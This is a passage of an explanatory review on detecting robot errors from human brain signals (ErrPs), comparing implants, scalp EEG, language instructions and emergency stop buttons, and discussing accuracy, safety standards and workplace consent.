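Other recordings from inside the brain suggest a different order. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* reviews experiments in which people responded quickly with their hands. In these experiments, error signals appeared in the supplementary motor areas before the anterior cingulate cortex. Both regions could be the source of the negative peak on the scalp.

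The review and the insula study disagree about which of these regions responds first, perhaps partly because they rely on different measurements. The review compares when local voltages change after an error, whereas the insula study examined activity across a broad range of frequencies and estimated its direction of influence. The insula could respond early without producing the peak that scalp electrodes record. For decoder design, it matters whether the insula adds information that the scalp signal lacks, but the racing game did not test that directly.

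### How implants compare with scalp electrodes

Error detection can be poor even with electrodes inside the skull. Völker, Behncke and colleagues (2018), in *Intracranial Error Detection via Deep Learning*, analysed 24 recordings from 23 epilepsy patients in Freiburg and Prague. The patients had to press the correct one of two buttons despite distracting symbols, and erred in about 19 percent of trials. For each recording, the researchers trained several neural networks on the first 60 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

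The best network reached an average balanced accuracy of about 75 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Ferrez and Millán's scalp decoder reached about 81 percent on the same measure, but it was tested on only three people, who were responding to a machine's errors rather than their own.

Accuracy varied widely between recordings. In some, the network classified all or nearly all test trials correctly, and in others it did no better than chance. The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, since a typical test set contained only about 20 errors. Völker and colleagues suggest that some patients had no electrodes in useful places, because surgeons placed them according to the site of the epilepsy. They also considered a shortage of training examples, but accuracy did not rise significantly with the number of errors in the data.

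One electrode was rarely enough. With a single recording channel, the best network averaged only 59 percent, and informative channels lay in many parts of the brain. These patients' electrodes did not target the best sites for detecting errors. An implant designed for that purpose could, but it might still need to cover several of them.

Implants in the motor cortex, which controls movement, have produced some of the lowest false alarm rates. In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) detected 70 to 85 percent of errors offline and misclassified at most 3 percent of successes. Speech decoders can use a similar signal. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports identifying a speech implant's mistakes with up to 86 percent accuracy from activity in the part of the motor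 cortex that controls speech.

The table compares some of these results with scalp decoders from earlier experiments.

| Electrodes | Task | Errors detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp | Steering a robot arm that sometimes froze | 70% | 13% |
| Scalp | Watching a real arm respond to gestures | 87% | 7% |
| Scalp | Selecting flickering targets on a screen | 69% | 2% |
| Inside the brain, sites chosen for epilepsy | Steering a car by grasping | About 75% | About 5% |
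| Motor cortex | Giving commands through an implant (offline) | 70–85% | 0–3% |

The implants do well, but the best scalp decoders come close to them. The Graz decoder, in the first row, had the hardest task because it had no information about when an error might occur. The rows come from different people doing different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the skull. The results suggest, however, that having an obvious error at a known time matters about as much as where the electrodes are. Better recordings might have helped Baxter's decoder, which performed poorly despite good timing information, but not when the supervisor never noticed the mistake.

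### Slowing a cursor instead of reversing it

Gontier and colleagues found a way to use error signals during continuous movement. Four men with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who had implants in the motor cortex, moved a cursor by imagining movements. The researchers defined an error as any period when the cursor moved away from its target. During calibration the computer had the target's position, so it could label these periods and train a classifier to recognise them from brain activity alone.

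In the live test, the computer cut the cursor's speed to 30 percent whenever the classifier detected an error. The user could still see where the cursor was going and correct it, and a false alarm only slowed a good movement for a moment.

Three of the four men tried this, with mixed results. One, whose implant was nearly ten years old, improved on every measure, including the directness of the cursor's path. Another, who had a poor signal, had reached only about 37 percent of targets without the correction. He reached more with it, but his paths were no straighter. The third already reached nearly every target, and his speed and accuracy improved little. All three found the task easier. As with reversal, correction helped most when the original control was poor.

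The classifier could also detect errors slightly before the cursor began to move away from the target. When Gontier and colleagues trained it on brain activity from at least 80 milliseconds before that point, it detected errors sooner without a significant loss of accuracy. They suggest that users could already see the cursor going off course.

Just before and during errors, the motor cortex carried less information about the user's intended direction. The classifier may therefore also have detected poor commands, in addition to the user's reaction to their results. An autonomous robot's mistakes start in its own software, so a supervisor's brain activity would not contain this early sign of an error.

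### From correcting commands to supervising a robot

In the racing game too, the computer reversed a command it had decoded from the player. The player knew at once whether they had intended the lane change. Someone watching an autonomous robot has to work out what it is doing and whether that is right, and will probably have a weaker error response. None of the implant experiments described here tested how a supervisor reacts to a robot's independent choices.

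Another doubt is that a decoder could partly tell intended lane changes from unwanted ones by the brain activity that accompanies hand movement. Players normally made a grasp before an intended change, but an unwanted one could occur without a grasp. This difference would be useful in the game, where the aim is to cancel commands nobody gave, but a supervisor who sits still would not provide it.

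Real movement also makes the original commands easier to decode. In *sEEG-based brain-computer interfacing in a large adult and pediatric cohort*, 27 patients used electrodes deep in the brain to move a cursor. They achieved more than 80 percent accuracy in 29 of 31 tests when they moved, but in only 12 of 31 when they imagined moving. The racing game's results may therefore not carry over to people with paralysis, although the cursor experiment shows that some of them can benefit from a different implant.

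Surgery rules the method out for ordinary factory workers and robot operators, because the risks of an implant are hard to justify for someone who could press a stop button. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of the operation, and of devices and materials that changed after implantation. People can also lose abilities they have come to depend on the implant for. The studies are small, some count the same participants more than once, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

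Some people already have an implant because they cannot move a limb. The electrodes that decode their commands can also detect errors, so they need no further operation. One of Gontier and colleagues' participants, who has no voluntary movement below the neck, used the system to control a robot arm in a video game. The arm had to hold a cup steady under an ice dispenser until the cup was full. He finished faster when detected errors slowed the arm, even though the classifier was trained only on the cursor task.

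## Why detection varies between people, tasks and states of mind

The average accuracies in Achanccaray and colleagues' review range from 54 to 87.2 percent, but they can't be used to rank the decoders because the studies differed in design. In seven of the thirteen studies, the researchers made the robot err at random in 20 to 35 percent of trials. In the other six, unexpected behaviour arose as the robot learned or interacted with its surroundings. Researchers decoded the EEG live in eight studies and afterwards in five, using between 7 and 64 electrodes.

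The same decoder would get different scores with different robots, even if it always detected 60 percent of errors and had a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Robot's error rate | Accuracy of this decoder | Accuracy of never reporting an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 80% |
| 35% | 79.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

Decoders tend to be least useful where they score highest. In the review, the drilling decoder scored highest and the gesture decoder lowest, but only the gesture decoder was of much use. Both scored lower than a decoder that never reports an error would have.

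Luck also matters more in short tests. Over 50 trials, someone guessing between two equally common outcomes will score 62 percent or more about one time in 20. Over 500 trials, the equivalent score is about 54 percent. Experiments that change one thing at a time, with the same people and the same method, are a better guide to why detection varies.

### The same people with a cursor and a robot

*A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) compared two tasks in 11 people. In both, a target appeared on the left, right or top of a screen, and the person pressed the matching arrow key. A cursor then moved in one task, and NAO, a small humanoid robot, turned its head in the other. Both movements took 130 milliseconds and went the wrong way in about 35 percent of trials. The researchers decoded the recordings afterwards, and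 also tested each person's decoder from one task on the other.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Errors detected | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | 90.6% | 87.3% | 7.8% | 0.95 |
| Robot | Robot | 69.0% | 66.1% | 29.4% | 0.73 |
| Cursor | Robot | 68.3% | 34.9% | 13.6% | 0.68 |
| Robot | Cursor | 73.1% | 70.3% | 25.3% | 0.78 |

Accuracy was lower with the robot for every participant, by about 22 points on average. The brain's response had a similar shape in both tasks, and the difference between errors and correct movements peaked at almost the same time, but the response was much weaker for the robot. Ehrlich and Cheng think this is most likely because a turning head is visually more complex than a moving square. Some of the decoders' success in both tasks may have come from a red or green frame that appeared around the target a third of a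 second after the movement began, within the EEG window.

Decoding accuracy also varied between people. With the robot, it was above 75 percent for four of the 11 people and below 65 percent for three, one of whom was close to chance. Accuracy with the cursor did not reliably predict accuracy with the robot. The correlation between the two was only 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small. Screening people with a simple cursor task might therefore be a poor way to choose robot supervisors.

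### Moving a decoder to a new task

The third row of the table shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of a decoder. When the cursor decoder classified reactions to the robot, it was almost as accurate as the robot decoder but caught only about half as many errors. Its accuracy was similar because it raised fewer false alarms, and correct movements were more common than errors.

The AUC fell much less, from 0.73 to 0.68, so the cursor decoder could still rank the robot trials almost as well. Its threshold was probably the main problem. The decoder was trained on strong responses, so it classified many of the weaker ones as no response. Choosing a new threshold takes fewer examples than training a new decoder, and might have recovered much of the loss. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it.

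*Error-related Potential Variability* (Poole and Lee, 2023) compared watching a task with doing it. Nine people wore a headset with only four electrodes and watched, then played, two simple computer games. In one, a square moved towards a goal but went the wrong way in 20 percent of its steps. In the other, a circle had to avoid moving obstacles, and each collision counted as an error. The researchers trained decoders on each combination of game and role (watching or playing) and tested them on all four.

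Errors were easier to decode when people played than when they watched, as earlier research would suggest. A decoder usually lost about 5 to 8 points of balanced accuracy when tested on a different combination from the one it was trained on. Decoders trained on people playing the obstacle game raised few false alarms elsewhere but missed many errors, as the cursor decoder did with NAO. Training on watching and testing on playing worked better than the reverse.

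Both studies suggest that a decoder trained on very clear error signals may miss faint ones. Calibration should therefore use errors about as hard to notice as those the robot will make. But simple tasks provide many labelled errors quickly, so Poole and Lee favour a compromise in which people play the moving-square task rather than watch it.

Detection seems to depend less on how much time has passed than on the task. Ehrlich and Cheng cite earlier work in which the signal stayed stable for up to 600 days when the same person did the same task. Neither study tested whether one person's decoder works for another person.

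### What the robot looks like

Error signals were much harder to decode for NAO's head than for a cursor, so a robot's appearance might matter too. Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Robot Design in Decoding Error-related Information from EEG Signals*, showed 12 people at least 800 short videos each. In each video, either NAO or a robot without a human shape approached a ball and tried to lift it, sometimes dropping it.

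The median accuracy was 64.8 percent for the humanoid NAO and 64.0 percent for the other robot, a difference that chance could easily explain. A human shape seems to matter little, although with 12 people and accuracies this low, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The brain responded differently to the two machines. A decoder using the same recordings identified which robot a person was watching 78 percent of the time, more accurately than it recognised failures. This could cause trouble if a factory replaced its robot, because the decoder might react to the new machine's looks or movements. Behncke and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each robot and did not test either decoder on the other robot.

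### A busy mind and a bored one

A person may respond less strongly to the same robot when thinking about something else. John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, asked 24 people to guide an industrial robot arm, built for blasting surfaces clean with grit, while doing mental arithmetic. Participants held the arm with both hands and steered a dot on a screen to one of four targets while solving a sum whose answer identified the next target. In a third of trials, the arm hit an invisible barrier and stopped.

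The sums used numbers of one, two or three digits. As they became harder, the negative and positive peaks after an unexpected stop shrank. John and colleagues interpret this as reduced awareness of errors, but they did not ask people whether they had noticed the stop or test how well a decoder could detect the signal.

A busy mind may not be the whole explanation. With harder sums, people also pushed the arm less firmly and moved it more slowly, and their brain responses were smaller when they pushed less. A slow arm stops with less of a jolt, so the stop may have been less noticeable.

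The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the size of the response from the two seconds of EEG before the stop. They tested it only on recordings, but if it worked live, a robot could slow down whenever its supervisor was too busy to react strongly to a mistake.

Boredom can also weaken the signal. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots*, Fuji and Natsume (2024) studied people who helped a simulated robot find its way through a large maze. The robot asked them which way to go at each junction, and in 30 percent of trials it went another way. Achanccaray and colleagues report that some participants became bored in the second half of the task and their ErrPs shrank. Tiredness could have contributed, as could having already seen the robot go against their directions many times.

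Boredom is a particular concern when a robot rarely makes mistakes, because its supervisor may watch for hours with nothing to correct. Most experiments cannot reveal this problem because their robots err every few trials and their sessions last an hour or two.

### Movement, and a test in a real car

Most researchers keep muscle activity out of the EEG by having participants stay still. Behncke and colleagues, for example, seated theirs in a dim, electrically shielded room and used 128 electrodes. People who work alongside a robot have to move, which adds muscle activity to the recording.

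John and colleagues, whose participants moved both arms, had to clean their recordings thoroughly. They split each person's EEG into components that seemed to come from separate sources and discarded those that showed too little brain activity. Only about five components per person remained from 32 electrodes. They did this after the experiment, with all the data available, whereas a live decoder would have to clean the signal within a fraction of a second.

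An early road test was more encouraging. Zhang, Chavarriaga and Khaliliardali (2015), in *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task*, recorded EEG from 22 people in a driving simulator and eight in a real car. Before a junction, a display showed an arrow, and the decoder used the EEG to estimate whether the arrow differed from the direction the driver meant to take. Offline accuracy averaged about 70 percent in the simulator and 68 percent in the car, and results were similar in live tests.

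In this task, accuracy was therefore only slightly lower outside the laboratory. But the computer had the exact time the arrow appeared, and the error was only a wrong suggestion on a display. A driver whose car actually turned the wrong way would grab the wheel, and the muscle activity would interfere with the brain signal just as the decoder was reading it.

Later work has been piecemeal. The Swiss university EPFL and the carmaker Nissan continued the research. In *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience*, Chavarriaga, Ušćumlić and colleagues propose using brain signals to complement a car's sensors. Protzak and Gramann (2018), in *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving*, compared a different brain response, the response to sounds, in the laboratory and on the road. *Investigating multilevel cognitive processing within error-free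 and error-prone feedback conditions*, which covers both driving a car and watching one, notes that there is little research on drivers' brain responses when a vehicle leaves its lane. A decade after the driving test, Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed thirteen robot studies, none of which took place outside a laboratory.

### Watching, and knowing what is right

However good the decoder, the person must be watching closely enough to notice the error and must know what the right action is.

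Even attentive people miss small errors. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026), volunteers steered a cursor across a screen with a small joystick. In half the trials, the cursor veered off course by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees at the halfway point. One group of 16 people reported after each trial whether the cursor had veered. Although they knew what to look for, they missed 63 percent of the 3-degree errors and 21 percent of the 6-degree ones.

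The positive peak was much smaller after errors that people missed. For 6-degree errors, it averaged 1.46 microvolts when people noticed them and 0.43 when they did not. For 3-degree errors, the averages were 0.47 and 0.12.

This puts a ceiling on detection. Let s be the share of errors that the person notices, t the decoder's detection rate for those, and f its false alarm rate. If an unnoticed error triggers the decoder no more often than a correct action does,

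overall detection rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f

At the rates from the live test at Graz (t = 70 percent, f = 13.2 percent), a decoder would catch about 58 percent of the 6-degree errors and 34 percent of the 3-degree ones. If the person looked away, s would be zero, and the decoder would raise alarms equally often for right and wrong actions. Small errors can matter a great deal in robot surgery, one of the settings Liu and colleagues have in mind.

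In the laboratory, a light or a target usually shows the person which action is right. Outside the laboratory, a supervisor may be wrong about which bolt the robot should tighten. A correct action could then evoke an ErrP, and a better decoder would only pass the supervisor's mistake to the robot more reliably. If the person and the robot are wrong in the same way, there may be no ErrP at all. In Fuji and Natsume's maze, a person who did not know the route could react when the robot disobeyed but could not tell whether its turn was a mistake.

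Few experiments have explored such cases. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials in HRI* (2025), a conference poster, notes that most studies use choices between two options and proposes a more realistic task with less obvious errors. Ehrlich and Cheng ask what happens when a robot does the right thing at an awkward moment, or when people disagree about what is right.

### When real errors are rare

Researchers stage errors because waiting for real ones would take too long. If a decoder needs 50 examples of errors and the robot acts every six seconds, the recording takes about 17 minutes at an error rate of 30 percent, but more than eight hours at 1 percent.

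A rare error may produce a stronger or weaker response than the staged ones, and it is hard to predict which. If the ErrP partly reflects surprise, a mistake by a robot that almost never errs should evoke a larger response. For this reason, John and colleagues limited the unexpected stops to a third of trials to keep people from anticipating them. But someone who has watched a reliable robot for hours may be bored, or may trust it so much that they stop checking, and their response would then be weak or absent.

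Errors are also more varied outside the lab. A robot in an experiment makes the same mistake dozens of times, and the decoder learns the brain's response to that mistake. A working robot could drop a part one day and pick up the wrong tool a month later. Judging by the move from cursor to robot, a decoder trained on one kind of error could miss many errors of another kind, even if the person noticed them all.

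Achanccaray and colleagues recommend exploration and assembly tasks in which errors arise naturally. Such tasks would make the errors more realistic, but not necessarily rare, because a robot that is still learning makes many mistakes. Testing the response to rare errors would require people to supervise a reliable robot for many hours, and would yield only a handful of errors per person to analyse.

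### What could make detection more reliable

One remedy is to train decoders on many people, as the Graz group did with its generic decoder, which beat chance for 11 of 16 new users. More data would probably help with ordinary differences between people, but not with people who have no clear ErrP. The data would also need to cover different tasks. Ehrlich and Cheng point to methods that adapt an existing decoder to a new task with a few new examples, which may be more realistic than a decoder that works for everyone from the start.

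Better electrodes would make the method easier to use. Ehrlich and Cheng describe current EEG equipment as cumbersome, expensive and sensitive. They had built a mobile system for about $800 but had not yet tested it on ErrPs. Achanccaray and colleagues consider wireless equipment necessary for safety around robots. Neither better electrodes nor wireless equipment guarantees higher accuracy. Behncke and colleagues used 128 electrodes in a shielded room and still averaged under 65 percent.

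Liu and colleagues tried to improve people's performance instead of the decoder. One group of 16 people trained on a steering task for five days, with 320 trials a day. In each trial, they reported what they saw and then learned whether they were right. Another 16 people did the same task but received feedback based on a decoder's output. They saw a green circle if the output matched what the cursor had done and a red cross if it did not. This second group took a short test without feedback before each day's training.

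| Errors noticed | Ordinary feedback, day 1 | Ordinary feedback, day 5 | EEG feedback, day 1 | EEG feedback, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 50% | 37% | 31% | 53% |
| 6 degrees | 69% | 77% | 72% | 90% |

The group with EEG feedback improved significantly at both sizes of error, and the other group did not. By the last day, the difference between the groups was significant for 6-degree errors and just short of significance for 3-degree ones.

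The results for the smallest errors are limited evidence of improvement. The EEG group started well behind, so some of its gain could be a return to a normal level after an unlucky first day. Each daily test had 64 trials, with only about eight errors of each size per person. People would also score higher on these trials just by reporting errors more readily.

It is also uncertain whether the brain signal caused the result, because the EEG group got its feedback sooner and did not have to answer a question after each training trial. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a control group that receives fake EEG feedback with the same appearance and timing. They had expected the training to produce a larger positive peak than ordinary practice did, but found no significant difference between the groups.

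If the gain is real, it would help a robot's supervisor by raising s, the share of errors noticed. With the Graz decoder's rates, raising s from 31 to 53 percent would increase the overall detection rate for the smallest errors from about 31 to 43 percent. That is a modest improvement for five days of training, but it could be worthwhile for a surgeon who operates through a robot every week. However, the volunteers steered the cursor themselves, and nobody has tested whether the skill carries over to watching a machine that moves on its own.

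## How a brain signal differs from code, instructions and a stop button

MIT's publicity for the first Baxter experiment presented the brain signal as a way to direct robots without language. According to the laboratory's text in Robohub's *Mind control* (2017), people too often have to teach robots human language or give them explicit commands for very specific tasks. Daniela Rus, the laboratory's director, imagined directing a robot "without needing to type a command, push a button or even say a word". She also said that "the machine adapts to you, and not the other way around".

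That last claim is only partly true. The computer fit a decoder to each volunteer, but the volunteers also had to adapt, for example by keeping their eyes on one point and sitting through calibration. DelPreto and colleagues describe their later drilling system as more intuitive than learning button presses, a vocabulary or programming. Volunteers didn't try those alternatives in either experiment, so the comparison is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

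### What a person can convey

Code specifies what the robot should do in every case the programmer has foreseen. An instruction specifies a result, such as a box on a shelf, and leaves the steps to the robot. An ErrP indicates at most that something seems wrong to the person watching, without specifying the steps or the result. It also cannot start a task, because the robot must act before anyone can react.

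In *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called natural language understanding a largely unsolved problem. As an alternative to instructions, they proposed that factory workers wear EEG sensors and augmented-reality goggles.

Robots now cope much better with plain language. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model received a simple goal, such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf, and wrote its own code to achieve it. It practised each of ten tasks five times, then tried each task in ten new scenes with only its notes and code to help. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus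 and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots can work this way too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Its fifth version was a good likeness.

A person who cannot program can now often instruct a robot with a sentence, which conveys far more than a brain signal. The person could still state the goal in words and have a decoder use ErrPs to flag bad steps along the way. ErrPs would not have helped much with the laundry, because an override needs a better action to switch to and none of the models had one.

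### The information in one detection

Information theory puts a number on how little an ErrP conveys. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has probability q, the uncertainty before anyone answers is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Take a robot that errs in 30 percent of its actions, and a decoder with the rates from the live test at Graz, a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 13.2 percent. Before the decoder gives any output, the uncertainty about whether an action was wrong is

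H(0.3) ≈ 0.881 bits

The decoder raises an alarm after 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.132 = 30.2 percent of actions. Of those actions, 69.4 percent are wrong. Of the 69.8 percent without an alarm, 12.9 percent are wrong. The uncertainty that remains is

after an alarm: H(0.694) ≈ 0.888 bits

after no alarm: H(0.129) ≈ 0.555 bits

The information in one detection is the average reduction in uncertainty:

0.881 − (0.302 × 0.888 + 0.698 × 0.555) ≈ 0.23 bits

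An alarm raises the estimated chance of error from 30 percent to 69 percent. This is useful because an error is now more likely than not, even though the uncertainty is slightly greater, since 69 percent is a little closer to even odds than 30 percent.

A perfect decoder would provide 0.88 bits, so this one provides about a quarter of the possible information. For a robot that errs in only 5 percent of its actions, the same decoder would provide about 0.06 bits. The decoder in the drilling experiment, at its estimated rates, provided about 0.004 bits. In the Baxter experiment, the computer sent the robot one binary digit per trial, but a digit that is often wrong carries much less than one bit of information.

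In the drilling task, even a perfect error signal would not always have identified the correct target. With three targets and Baxter choosing correctly 70 percent of the time, the uncertainty about the correct target was about 1.18 bits. Perfect error detection would remove 0.88 bits, leaving 0.30 bits of uncertainty about which other target to choose when the first was wrong. The person supplied that information with wrist gestures. An instruction can convey far more information at once. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely tasks for a robot conveys about 10 bits, as much as 44 detections at the Graz rates.

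### What "without reprogramming" leaves out

The volunteers changed Baxter's behaviour without reprogramming it, in the narrow sense that nobody edited its program while they were correcting it. Pressing a button in a lift also changes what the lift does without reprogramming it.

The engineers had programmed the system beforehand. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues describe a Python controller that set where Baxter reached, supplied the path for each of the arm's seven joints and coordinated the timing. A small circuit board passed event codes to the EEG equipment and returned the decoder's output. The controller waited for that output, then applied a fixed rule to switch targets or continue.

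The engineers had therefore decided what the alternatives were, when the volunteer's reaction counted, and what the robot would do about it. The volunteer's brain supplied only the value of the bit. If both objects had been wrong, or if Baxter had been about to drop one, an ErrP would still have sent the arm to the other target.

The same kind of brain response had different effects in other experiments because the researchers wrote a different rule for each system. It gave volunteers back control of a frozen arm at Graz, removed a letter in the spellers, and stopped the drill until the supervisor could gesture. Someone who switched systems would have to learn what their reaction did in the new one.

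Learning from ErrPs comes closer to the promise than an override, because it changes the robot's later choices without anyone writing new code. But in the Bremen gesture experiments, the researchers still had to supply the possible movements, the learning rule and the size of the reward. The robot could therefore learn when to move left but not invent a new movement.

A reward can also arrive later than an override, as long as the program knows which action it belongs to. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated arm to carry a can by decoding two-second stretches of EEG, which is an acceptable wait when teaching a robot but would be a long one when stopping it.

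Language models can go further, since they write new code in response to a goal, but they also depend on prepared tools. The AI company Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

### Speed, reliability and effort

Baxter's decoder took just over 0.8 seconds to produce a result, long enough for a person to press a nearby button, although Rus spoke of instructing a robot instantaneously.

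Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed the last part of that action. Twelve young men watched an industrial robot repeat a task while they held three fingers on a touch pad. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit a stop button on a hand-held control unit. Moving the hand from the pad to the button took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. The men were fastest with large buttons on the front of the unit.

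Timing started when the fingers left the pad, so these times exclude how long the men took to notice the fault. To beat Baxter's decoder, a person would have to start moving their hand within roughly 0.65 to 0.7 seconds of the arm's first movement. People wearing a motorised brace in the orthosis experiment took 0.75 seconds on average to feel a wrong push and press a button. Judging by these figures, a person whose hand is already near a button is about as fast as the decoder, but slower if the button is across the room.

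| Channel | Measured time | Reliability | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ErrP (first Baxter experiment) | 0.81–0.83 s after the arm starts to move | 64% accuracy, offline | An EEG cap, calibration and constant attention |
| Wrist gesture (drilling experiment) | About 1.1 s after the hand starts to move | 74% of free gestures read correctly | Forearm electrodes and a free hand |
| Stop button | 0.11–0.17 s after the hand starts to move | No decoding needed | A free hand close to the button |

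The times for the gesture and the button exclude the time a person takes to notice the error, whereas the ErrP time includes it.

The channels differ more clearly in false alarms than in speed. In about five hours, the gesture decoder reported 17 gestures that nobody had made, or one every 18 minutes. At the rate measured in the Graz experiment, an ErrP decoder that ran continuously would raise a false alarm about every 14 seconds, or about 75 times as often.

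Other systems that infer what people want have raised similar doubts. Sanfeliu (2026) notes that human behaviour is random enough to make such inferences uncertain, and that some researchers have started to favour signals people give explicitly. In Sanfeliu's experiments, a person and a robot carry an object together, and two methods of predicting the person's intention are compared against a button interface and voice commands.

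Speech and gestures also have problems. In *Walk Along*, Zhang, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) had 218 people, nearly all engineering students, steer the four-legged robot Spot along a winding route. People liked voice commands best when they could walk with the robot, although 29 percent preferred gestures. Those who stood still and used gestures often confused left and right, because a robot facing its operator appears to turn left when it turns to its own right. An ErrP has no direction, so it avoids this confusion but cannot steer a robot. Zhang and colleagues also note that noise interferes with voice control and that gloves can make gestures impractical.

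A brain signal takes less effort than code, instructions or a stop button in that the person does not have to do anything deliberately, but they do have to watch the robot. Someone who has told a robot to fetch a box can turn to other work, whereas someone who supervises it through ErrPs has to follow every movement that might go wrong.

### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, defines an emergency stop device as manually actuated, so an ErrP decoder cannot be one, however accurate it is. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025 and may change the wording, but the other requirements would also be hard for a decoder to meet.

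A stop button must work with a single human action, be available at all times and override every other function of the machine without interfering with other protective measures, such as the release of a trapped person. An ErrP decoder is unavailable whenever the person looks away, takes off the EEG cap or moves enough to obscure the signal.

After an emergency stop, the machine must also stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the stop device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. The drilling robot instead waited 3.5 seconds for a gesture after an EEG stop and then continued by itself. That was sensible with so many false alarms, but it would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. If every alarm required a manual reset, a continuously running decoder with the Graz false alarm rate would need about four resets a minute.

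ISO also requires stop buttons to be designed so that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing one. Baxter's override would not meet this requirement, because a false alarm sent the arm to the wrong target.

Emergency stops are only a backup and, according to ISO, must not replace guards and other safeguards. A decoder could add another layer of protection by slowing or pausing a robot, as long as the button and the guards still worked without it.

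### Who might gain most

The case for using a brain signal is strongest for people who can neither speak nor move reliably. In Robohub's article, Salazar-Gomez suggests they could spell through a series of yes-or-no choices, and compares this with the blinks Jean-Dominique Bauby used to write a memoir after a stroke.

Spelling this way would be slow. Picking one of 26 letters or a space takes about 4.75 bits if all are equally likely. At the Graz rates, a question with even odds yields about 0.26 bits, so each character would take about 19 questions even with the most efficient coding. At the Baxter sessions' pace of about one trial every 11 seconds, that is more than three minutes per character. Faster questions and word prediction would help. Even so, someone who can still blink on purpose has a much clearer signal, so the method would be most valuable to people who have no other way to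 communicate. The Baxter volunteers came from the general population, so the results cannot show how well the method would work for people with paralysis.

Workers who need both hands for their job might also benefit, especially in places too noisy for voice commands, but their movements disturb the EEG. People who program a robot at close range are weaker candidates because they often already hold a control unit with a stop button. They do face danger, though. Collins cites a Japanese survey in which a third of robot injuries involved programming, and half of those followed a wrong movement by the robot.

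### A reaction is not a decision

A person who notices a robot's mistake may decide to let it continue, perhaps because the mistake is harmless or stopping halfway would do more damage. With a stop button, they can simply not press it, but a robot that responds to ErrPs may stop anyway, because the decoder uses the first moments of the person's reaction, when they may not have thought it through. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues write that the signal occurs whether someone recognises an error consciously or unconsciously.

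The reaction may also conflict with what the person wants. Someone startled by a quick movement may realize a second later that it was a good one, but a robot that learns from ErrPs could already have lost reward for it. A person can agree to wear the cap without agreeing to each correction.

One solution is for the robot to ask the person when it detects an ErrP, as the drilling robot did. This is better than acting on the reaction directly, but it takes time and requires a free hand, and the drilling robot still carried on if it detected no response. A person who cannot move would need another deliberate signal, such as an imagined movement that a second decoder could recognise.

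Consent is harder to secure at work, where an employer may insist on the equipment. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend their system for factories partly because wearables "can be enforced" there. Their design, the "Consciousness Cloud", gives robots shared access to the mental states of everyone in the workspace. A dashboard displays each worker's raw EEG and estimates of stress, engagement and interest, and they suggest a floor manager could use it.

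A stop button records only that someone pressed it, while a headset records brain activity throughout a shift, including reactions the worker would have kept private. An employer could limit the intrusion by having the headset process the EEG itself, send only a stop signal and delete the rest. Workers would also need to be able to switch the headset off without penalty and have an ordinary stop button within reach when they did.
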